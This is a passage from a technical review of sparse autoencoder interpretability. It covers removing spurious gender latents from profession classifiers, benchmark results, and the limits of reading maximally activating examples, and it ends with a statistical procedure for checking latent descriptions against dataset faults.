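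Linear classifiers were trained to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and from Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia, the classifier's answer matched the person's profession for 61.9% of the test biographies. It matched the person's gender for 87.4%, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A perfect classifier would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender, because half the people in each profession in the test set are men.

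With four equal groups, these two figures also give the accuracy on people who break the training pattern:

average accuracy on female professors and male nurses = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

For the Pythia classifier this is 24.5%, while the average for male professors and female nurses is 99.3%.

### Removing latents by hand

The method, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT, has four steps:

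1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training set, and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold.
2. Have a person decide whether each of these latents is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero inside the language model.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same training set, with activations from the altered model.

Measuring the effects in step 1 exactly would mean running the model again for every latent. For a latent with activation a, the researchers instead used the approximation

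change in loss if the latent is removed ≈ −a × (slope of the loss with respect to a)

Suppose a latent for "she" has an activation of 4 in a nurse's biography, and each extra unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.3. Removing the latent should then raise the loss by about 1.2. The slope of the loss can change between 0 and the latent's actual activation, so the researchers averaged it over ten points in that range. They summed the effects over all the tokens in each biography, then averaged over biographies.

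This left 67 latents on Pythia and 46 on Gemma. They came from SAEs on the residual stream and on the separate components of each layer, so the removals acted at many points in the model. For step 2, the researchers read the texts from a general corpus that activated each latent most strongly, and looked at which output tokens the latent made more likely. Many of the Pythia latents detected gendered pronouns or names, while a few responded to nursing or academic subjects. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant.

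The table gives percentages on the test set. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy in any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Latents judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
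| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels removed | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After latents were removed and the classifiers retrained, both did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining on the same biased biographies did not restore the reliance on gender, presumably because the altered activations carried too little information about gender to be useful. Retraining was essential on Gemma because removing 43 of the 46 latents had damaged the classifier, and its weights had to adapt to what remained.

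Removing latents also worked better than removing neurons, a term that here includes single dimensions of the residual stream. The researchers found almost none of the neurons interpretable, so they could not judge them by hand. Using gender labels to choose neurons didn't solve the problem, because the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender also helped predict profession.

The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text using only how closely the model's representation of it matches each concept in a list, is a stronger baseline. On Gemma it did much better than removal without retraining, but worse than removal with retraining. Marks and colleagues did not compare their method with editing the biographies. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and deleting first names would have removed much of what the Pythia latents detected, and a word count would have shown that these words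 correlated with the label.

The judges also knew which correlation to look for, since Marks and colleagues had created it. Someone who didn't know would probably still have noticed so many latents for pronouns and names, but a subtler pattern would be a harder test. On Gemma, the researchers also left out latents that fire mainly on the beginning-of-text marker because they couldn't interpret them. Such latents can have large effects.

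### How the benchmark chooses latents

Reading dozens of latents by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the test in two ways. One version has Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the latents that contribute most to the biased classifier, and removes those it considers unrelated to profession. The other version trains a second probe to predict gender and removes the latents that contribute most to that probe. A latent's contribution is

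(d · w) × (mean activation on women's biographies − mean activation on men's)

where d is the latent's direction in the SAE's decoder and w is the gender probe's weights. If d · w is 0.4 and the means are 3 and 0.5, the contribution is 1.

The result is a score for how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

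By this formula, Marks and colleagues' manual removals score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma before retraining.

Claude was only a moderately reliable judge. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted Claude's prompt where it disagreed with them. Even then, its agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss connections between latents and concepts. But SAE scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the faster version without the filter seemed a reasonable substitute for ranking SAEs.

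*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adopted the version with the gender probe and usually removed 20 latents. Marks and colleagues had used a similar selection only for comparison with their own judgments. The benchmark measures whether an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate latents, and an SAE could score well even if nobody could tell from examples what its latents respond to. It can't test whether a person would discover an unknown correlation, because the probe needs gender labels. Anyone who has those labels already suspects gender, and could use them to balance the training set if it contained all four groups.

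### Results for newer autoencoders

SAEBench compared seven kinds of SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents together in a hierarchy, scored best at removing spurious correlations. They did not have this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

Most other kinds of SAE got worse as their width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and the decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents removed. A wider SAE may split gender into many narrow latents, such as separate ones for "she" in medical and in academic texts, so that removing 20 leaves more of them behind. Someone inspecting a wider SAE by hand may likewise have to find more latents to fully remove a spurious feature.

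*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs specialised for a subject raised the worst group's accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5%. This improvement is less certain because the comparison seems to mix two ways of choosing latents. The general SAE's figures are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by choosing latents manually, whereas the specialised SAE's latents were chosen using gender labels. After retraining, the difference was only half a percentage point (89.0% against 89.5%).

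Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether several SAEs work better than one. In what they call naive bagging, they trained eight SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and pooled their latents. In boosting, they trained each new SAE on what the earlier ones had failed to reconstruct. For comparison, they trained one large SAE with as many latents as the eight together. They used Pythia-70M and removed the 20 latents that contributed most to a gender probe.

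| Professions | One large SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting scored highest on all four pairs, but its confidence intervals overlapped with those of the large SAE every time. Naive bagging probably did badly because the eight SAEs learned similar latents. If each had five latents for gender, there would be 40 in all, and removing 20 would leave half.

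These scores are all very low. If the gap between biased and balanced training was 31 percentage points, as it was for Marks and colleagues on Pythia, a score of 0.066 means a gain of about two points. An ensemble can therefore be the best method in the table and still leave the classifier almost as biased as before. Marks and colleagues removed more latents, at many points in the model, and trained their SAEs on about 2 billion tokens, while Gadgil and colleagues used a single layer and 100 million tokens.

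Rankings on this benchmark also depend on the model and the sparsity. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested a new training method for SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The new method beat standard training at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better when up to about 110 latents were active per token, and the new method was better above that.

### Letting a language model rank the latents

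Kantamneni and colleagues used removal to investigate why their sparse probes often did badly when the test texts differed from the training texts. The probes might have relied on spurious latents, or on relevant latents that did not generalize to the test texts.

To test for spurious latents, the researchers chose three tasks on which the probes had done badly. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. They then told OpenAI's o1 model how the test texts would differ and asked it to rank the descriptions by relevance, placing spurious latents lower. They trained probes on the top latent alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

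| Task | Change in the test texts | Change in AUC from eight latents to one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "living room"? | Translated into French | +0.024 |
| Does one text follow from another? | A deliberately difficult version | +0.052 |
| Was this historical figure a politician? | Altered names or cartoon characters | −0.077 |

The minus sign in the last row corrects the paper's main text, which says that the AUC "increases" by 0.077. The text then concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which only makes sense if the AUC fell. The plot's caption also says that one dataset did not improve, and the appendix says that pruning failed on this task.

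The two gains and the loss almost exactly cancel out, and even the gains were small compared with the original problem. On the "living room" task, the top latent had an AUC of about 1 in English and 0.640 in French, so the probe with all eight latents must have scored about 0.616 in French. Removing the other seven latents recovered only about 6% of the fall from English to French. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason for the poor results.

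### The "living room" latent

The top latent, number 122774, is clearly relevant to the task. It is the one that didn't respond to the French phrase, and when Kantamneni and colleagues tried translations into 15 languages, it was less active on all of them than on the English phrase. But it must have activated on some French test sentences, or its AUC would have been exactly 0.5. Some translations may have kept English words, or the latent may respond weakly to something else in the sentences.

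The table lists all eight latents in o1's order.

| Rank | Latent | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122774 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 98707 | Indoor spaces and times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 100016 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 7498 | Locations within a house | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 78823 | Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.670 | 0.453 |
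| 6 | 116246 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| 7 | 40168 | Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| 8 | 51330 | Scientific materials and laboratory equipment | 0.732 | 0.648 |

Latent 51330, which o1 ranked last, had the highest AUC in French, at 0.648. Its lead over the "living room" latent could easily be chance, because an AUC measured on 300 texts typically varies by about 0.03. However, its AUC is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is surprising for a latent that supposedly responds to laboratory equipment.

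Kantamneni and colleagues say that o1's ranking roughly follows the French results. That is true of the first seven latents, for which the rank correlation is 0.75, but including latent 51330 reduces it to 0.17. Ranking the latents by their AUC in English gives 0.21, so o1's judgments predicted the French results no better than the English scores did.

### Relevant latents that don't generalise

The shop's order numbers could generalise without being relevant, and a latent can also be relevant without generalising:

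| | Still predicts the label on new texts | No longer predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A latent for "living room" in every language | A latent for the phrase in English only, on French texts |
| Irrelevant | A latent for gender, where most nurses are women | The same latent, where half of the nurses are men |

Marks and colleagues' test set differed from the training set in how gender was related to profession, so removing latents for gender addressed that difference. In the "living room" task, the language changed, and removing irrelevant latents could not make latent 122774 activate on French text.

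The two problems therefore need different remedies. One can remove a spurious latent or add texts that break the correlation, but removing a relevant latent that is too narrow discards the probe's best evidence. Adding French training texts would help a sparse probe only if the SAE had latents that responded to the French phrase. The narrow latent also isn't evidence of a fault in the dataset, because the English labels can all be correct.

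New data can't prove that a latent is relevant either. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the description of latent 51330 may be wrong, or that the French test set may have its own spurious feature. For example, the sentences without "living room" might more often be about science, and translation would preserve that difference. Reading the French sentences that activate the latent, and counting how often each topic occurs under each label, would help distinguish the two explanations.

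## Whether maximally activating examples can be trusted

Many of the earlier findings began with a person or a language model reading the texts that activated a latent most strongly and naming what they had in common. In 2021, researchers at Google found that this method can show a clear pattern for a single neuron in one dataset and a completely different pattern for the same neuron in another. Latents do better than neurons in several ways, but the strongest examples are still an unrepresentative sample of the texts that activate a latent. They also reveal little about whether a classifier uses the latent or whether a dataset is at fault.

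### Neuron 221 in three datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a 2018 language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. They called each number a neuron, although it is a single dimension of the final layer's output, much like the raw dimensions that Bricken and colleagues read. To interpret a neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences by the neuron's value and looked for a pattern among those with the highest values.

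| Source of the sentences | Number of sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora, a question-and-answer website | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | Reports of events, beginning with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Someone who had read only the Quora questions would probably have called this a neuron for songs.

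To find out how common such patterns were, the researchers read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

| Kind of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
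|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences for a random direction had a pattern as often as those for a neuron did, even though a random direction isn't expected to represent a concept. A shared pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents anything. This also applies to dense probes, which are directions too. Kantamneni and colleagues might have seen some pattern in the Pile tokens that a probe scored highest, regardless of what the probe had learned. Their finding about full stops was convincing because they also counted the full stops in the dataset.

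Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets, the fourth of which was another sample of Wikipedia. This average may cover very few neurons, because the results by dataset add up to only 25 sets. That would be about six neurons if the annotators read all four datasets for each one.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The main one is that each dataset contains a narrow range of sentences. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector, so the datasets occupy different regions of the model's activation space. Suppose a neuron's value rises for song titles, for dates and for characters handling objects. Characters handling objects are rare in Quora questions, and song titles are rare in novels, so the top examples from each dataset show whichever of the three it contains.

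Activation values can help show when top examples are misleading. The researchers compared each neuron's top ten values between pairs of datasets, and the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset had a higher value than every top sentence from the other, which someone comparing only the lists of sentences would miss.

The second cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors. If one question about a song has a high value, similar questions probably do too, and they fill the list even if the neuron has no general connection with songs. The evidence for this cause is weaker. The researchers measured how closely the top sentences resembled a set of near neighbours, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both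 scores are very low.

The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. The 1% of Quora questions least like the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these questions did not eliminate the illusion.

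Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. For 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more common as the neuron's value rose in all four datasets, or steadily less common in all four. If the datasets were unrelated, the rates in the individual datasets would predict only about 0.06%. Most of these tokens were very common words such as "can" and "is". The researchers found these connections by looking at the whole range of values, and would not have found them from the top ten sentences alone.

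### What carries over to latents

A neuron has a value for every sentence, so any dataset has ten sentences that activate it most, even if nothing in the dataset is relevant to the neuron. A latent is usually inactive, so if a latent for song titles never fires on a set of Wikipedia passages, the researcher sees only zeros and learns that the passages contain no useful examples.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens from RedPajama, a large public corpus. On average, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with only 1% on text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAEs' training data.

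Latents also do better than random directions, whereas BERT's neurons did not. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested the concept names assigned to latents, neurons and random directions in a model that processed descriptions of clinical trials. On the task of predicting whether a trial would be completed, 46% of latents passed a standard test, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. On a harder test, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%. Latents are therefore better candidates for having a single meaning, but most still failed each test.

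A narrow dataset can mislead someone about a latent just as it can about a neuron. If the dataset comes from a shop that sells only lamps, a latent that responds to any complaint about late deliveries will seem to respond only to complaints about late lamps.

It is harder to measure how much this affects descriptions in practice. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), one language model described about 250 latents and another used the descriptions to predict what would activate them. The researchers repeated this with text from the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub and C4, a collection of web pages. Average scores changed little, but the scores of individual latents changed a lot. By one of the four scores, the ten best-described latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random lists of ten out of 250 would, which share 0.4 latents on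 average.

However, drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the lists about as much as switching corpora did. Much of the change must therefore be noise in the scores, and it doesn't show that the latents mean different things in different corpora. The descriptions remained similar by two automatic measures, though such measures often rate unrelated short texts as similar too. The experiment does show that a good score from one set of examples is weak evidence about a particular latent.

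### Weaker activations

Most of the texts that activate a latent do so weakly and never appear among the top examples. Templeton and colleagues checked about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, chosen for their simple meanings, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each text fitted the latent's description. The strongest activations all fitted well, but the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for machine parts.

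They suggest several explanations: the model may use weak activations to represent low confidence or a related idea, the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

Critics replied that, by Anthropic's own ratings, text at the Golden Gate latent's median activation had nothing to do with the bridge. A name based on the top examples would then be wrong for most of the texts that activate the latent. Both sides can be right. Suppose a latent fires 100 times at strength 10, always on the bridge, and 900 times at strength 1, never on the bridge. The bridge texts make up only 10% of its activations but account for 1,000 of the 1,900 units of total activation, or 53%.

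How much this matters to someone checking a dataset depends on how they use the latent. In a sparse probe, strong activations affect the output more than weak ones. A count of how many texts activate the latent treats every activation equally, and in this example it would mostly count texts that have nothing to do with the bridge. Counting only activations above some threshold would help, as long as the researcher chooses the threshold before comparing the labels.

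A latent can still have several meanings when its weak activations are ignored. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a kind of SAE whose latents are either on or off, which removes weak activations altogether. These latents still had mixed meanings, and the paper calls its main result negative.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how a latent's meaning changes with activation strength, without using descriptions, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They showed a reader five short extracts, four that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asked which was the odd one out. All four activating extracts came from the same tenth of the latent's range of activations. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

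The researchers did the test themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so these activations are not just noise. The latents that were easiest to recognise overall were easy to recognise at every activation strength.

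In another version, all five extracts activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth. When the other four were among the strongest examples, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. When asked to find a strong example among four weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. Perhaps the strong example looked the most typical of the five, so the model picked one of the others. This would fit with strong activations having one clear meaning and weak ones several loosely related meanings.

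Like reading top examples, the test can't separate two properties that always occur together, such as order numbers and the words "Order ref."

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the top-activating examples were short and specific but missed much of what activated the latent. Descriptions based on examples from every tenth of the activation range were sometimes too broad to mean much.

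### Texts that a latent misses

Even if every text that activates a latent fits its description, the latent may not fire on many other texts that fit equally well. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate latent fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses generated text instead. A language model generates texts similar to 15 examples that activate a latent, and the latent's score is the share of the generated texts that activate it. Some latents with a clear meaning often failed to activate on these texts. In early trials, adding the latent's description to the examples made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent, which suggests that the descriptions left out or misstated something important.

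One latent in the on-or-off SAE was active on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest", but inactive on several other uses of the same words in the same passages. The usual scoring method did not detect this because it compared the activating texts with random ones, which seldom mention searching.

Two examples in *SAEExplainer* (2026) show how such mistakes arise. One latent's existing description was "third-person singular verbs", but new sentences written to fit it did not activate the latent. The latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the top examples fitted the wrong description. Another latent's description mentioned instructions for web development, but the latent responded to the programming language Dart.

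If a latent fires on only half the texts with a property, counting its activations will underestimate how common the property is. The count will also misstate how much the property's frequency differs between labels if the latent misses more of these texts under one label than the other.

### Latents from untrained models

A latent with a good description can also come from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of these models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each latent. In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider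 in the smallest models.

For comparison, they also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the untrained models did well because random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The latents from random models tended to activate most strongly on just one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

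Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. Their result is less of a problem for finding faults in datasets than for understanding models. An untrained model's latent for full stops might have exposed the fault in the ChatGPT dataset just as well, because the researcher only needed something that responded to full stops. But that latent would not have been evidence that the model had learned anything about punctuation.

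Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Descriptions of these latents scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This is limited evidence against SAEs, because the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, could still learn freely. When the researchers fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

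Their probing results matter more to anyone who uses a shortlist. For each task, they chose the single latent with the largest difference in means, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. At one level of sparsity, a probe on that latent was 70% accurate with an ordinary SAE and 65% accurate with the random encoder, where guessing would give 50%. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any label fairly well by chance. The top examples for such a latent may still have something in common, and a reader could mistake it for the reason the latent predicts the label.

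### Reading a news classifier's errors

SAEfarer, a tool that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranks latents by the mistakes of a trained classifier. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool gives each latent the score

(texts that activate the latent and have both chosen labels) / (all texts that activate the latent)

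For the shop, suppose a latent for sarcasm fires on 40 messages:

| | Labelled "complaint" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts "complaint" | 8 | 24 |
| Classifier predicts "other" | 2 | 6 |

This latent would rank near the top in a search for messages that the classifier wrongly calls complaints, with a score of 24/40, or 60%. But the tool treats the dataset's labels as correct. If the 24 messages are among the sarcastic complaints that the staff misunderstood, the errors are in the labels. The score also doesn't account for how many texts activate the latent, so a latent with two such errors in three texts would rank higher, at 67%.

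In the study, five PhD students who research interpretability each spent 30 minutes using SAEfarer, with an SAE of 6,144 latents, to explore a classifier trained on AG News. The students generally found the rankings helpful. For each example, the tool showed only the most active token and a few words on either side, and several students wanted to see whole articles. Some found latents with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable, but they could not tell from the snippets whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Pasting a snippet back into the tool could also give different activations, because the rest of the article had contributed to the original ones.

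The study did not count the faults the students found or compare the tool with another method. It is useful mainly because it shows that short examples limited experienced readers.

Examples from the paper's appendix have the same problem. One latent's strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are on international conflict in general. One of the strongest is on the snippet "are using 'em as weapons", from an article labelled "Business" that the classifier put under "World". The article may be about companies using something as a figurative weapon, in which case the label is probably right, but the snippet is too short to tell.

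Another latent responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. One of its weaker examples contains the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this to mean the aircraft carrier, but it could equally mean the starship in *Star Trek*.

### Three separate claims

Suppose the top 20 messages for one of the shop's latents all end in an order number. A researcher might draw three conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

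| Conclusion | What the top messages contribute | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| The latent detects order numbers | A description to test | Random messages that do and don't activate the latent |
| The classifier uses order numbers | Almost nothing | The latent's effect on the predictions, and a classifier retrained without it |
| The dataset is at fault | Messages to read | Counts under each label, and a definition of what the label should record |

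The first conclusion can be wrong while the third is right. The punctuation latent in the ChatGPT dataset had a wrong description, but the dataset did have a fault. A latent may also have an accurate description and strongly influence the classifier even though the dataset has no fault, as when a latent for dissatisfaction helps to identify complaints.

Whether the second conclusion holds depends on which model is meant. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent influences Claude's answers, but not that a probe trained on Claude's activations for some other task relies on the latent, because the probe has its own weights.

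Top examples can support the third conclusion most directly when the suspected fault is a wrong label, because a reader who has the whole text and knows the labelling rules can sometimes tell from that text alone that its label is wrong. A high activation cannot replace that judgment, since a latent flagged correct sentences in CoLA. A few clear errors at the top of a list also do not establish the dataset's error rate.

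### What 20 examples can establish

A random sample can limit how often a description is wrong, which the top examples cannot do. Let m be the share of a latent's activating texts that don't fit its description. If a researcher draws 20 of these texts at random, the chance that all 20 fit is

(1 − m)^20

This equals 5% when m is about 0.14, so if more than about 14% of the texts were misfits, all 20 examples would fit less than 5% of the time. In this sense, 20 fitting examples out of 20 limit the misfits to about 14% with 95% confidence.

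| Random examples read | Misfits found | Upper limit on the share of misfits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Suppose that 10,000 texts activate the latent and the researcher reads only the top 20. Even if all 20 fit, the other 9,980 might all be misfits, so the sample shows only that the share of misfits is at most 99.8%. The true share is probably much lower, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about how the latent behaves at weaker activations, and the evidence above shows that this behavior varies from latent to latent.

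A random sample of 20 will contain few strong activations, because most activations are weak. The researcher can instead divide the activating texts into four equal groups by strength and draw five from each. If the misfit shares in the groups are m₁ to m₄, the chance that all 20 fit is

[(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)(1 − m₄)]^5

For a given average m, this product is largest when the four shares are equal, so the chance is never more than (1 − m)^20. The limit of 14% therefore still holds for the latent as a whole, and the researcher has also read examples from every part of the range. The limit for any one group is much higher, at 45%, because it is based on only five fitting examples.

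These limits hold only if the researcher settles on the description before drawing the sample and takes only one example from each text, because repeated mentions in one text are not independent. Whoever judges the examples must also do so correctly. Testing many latents also produces false passes. If 100 latents each had 14% misfits, about five would still pass with all 20 sampled examples fitting the description.

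The limit applies only to the corpus that the sample came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation has to hold across contexts and datasets to help debug a model. The limit also covers only texts that activate the latent, so finding out how many relevant texts the latent misses requires a separate sample.

### A checking procedure

A researcher who suspects a fault because of a latent's top examples could check it in six steps:

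1. Write a description from a mixture of strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the latent's range.
2. Test the description on different texts. The same paper uses up to 50 activating examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. It adds up to 50 harder cases, in which the latent is inactive but one with a similar direction fires. These could show, for example, that a supposed latent for order numbers ignores phone numbers.
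3. Count how often the latent fires under each label, then count the property itself. A simple search can find order numbers, while a language model may have to identify requests for academic formatting.
4. Read the full texts where the latent and the label disagree, together with the labelling rules. The reader should decide on the correct label before seeing the existing one.
5. Repeat the second step on another corpus that contains the property in different surroundings.
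6. Remove the latent, retrain the classifier, and test it on texts where the property is equally common under both labels.

In the second step, it is best to sample each label separately, because misfits may be concentrated under one of them. Suppose a latent fires on 300 of the shop's 500 complaints and 100 of its 500 other messages, a gap of 40 percentage points, and 56 of these 400 messages (14%) don't fit the description. If all 56 are complaints, the property occurs in 244 complaints and 100 other messages, and the gap is only 29 points. If all 56 are labelled "other", the gap is 51 points. Counting the property directly avoids this uncertainty and also includes messages the latent missed.

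For the shop, the second corpus could include order numbers without the words "Order ref." and those words without a number. If the latent never fires on this corpus, the researcher should check that the corpus contains enough suitable examples before rejecting the description. With a dense probe, it also helps to read the top texts for a few random directions. If those texts show equally clear patterns, the pattern in the probe's top texts is not good evidence of what the probe learned.

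Retraining tests only whether the classifier relied on the property. If accuracy on the balanced texts improves, the original classifier was probably relying on the property in a way that reduced its accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the original classifier may not have used the property, or other latents may carry the same information, as they did in Fomin's experiment. Comparing the new classifier's predictions on pairs of texts that differ only in the property can distinguish these two cases. The shop could add an order number to a message, or delete one, and see whether the prediction changes.
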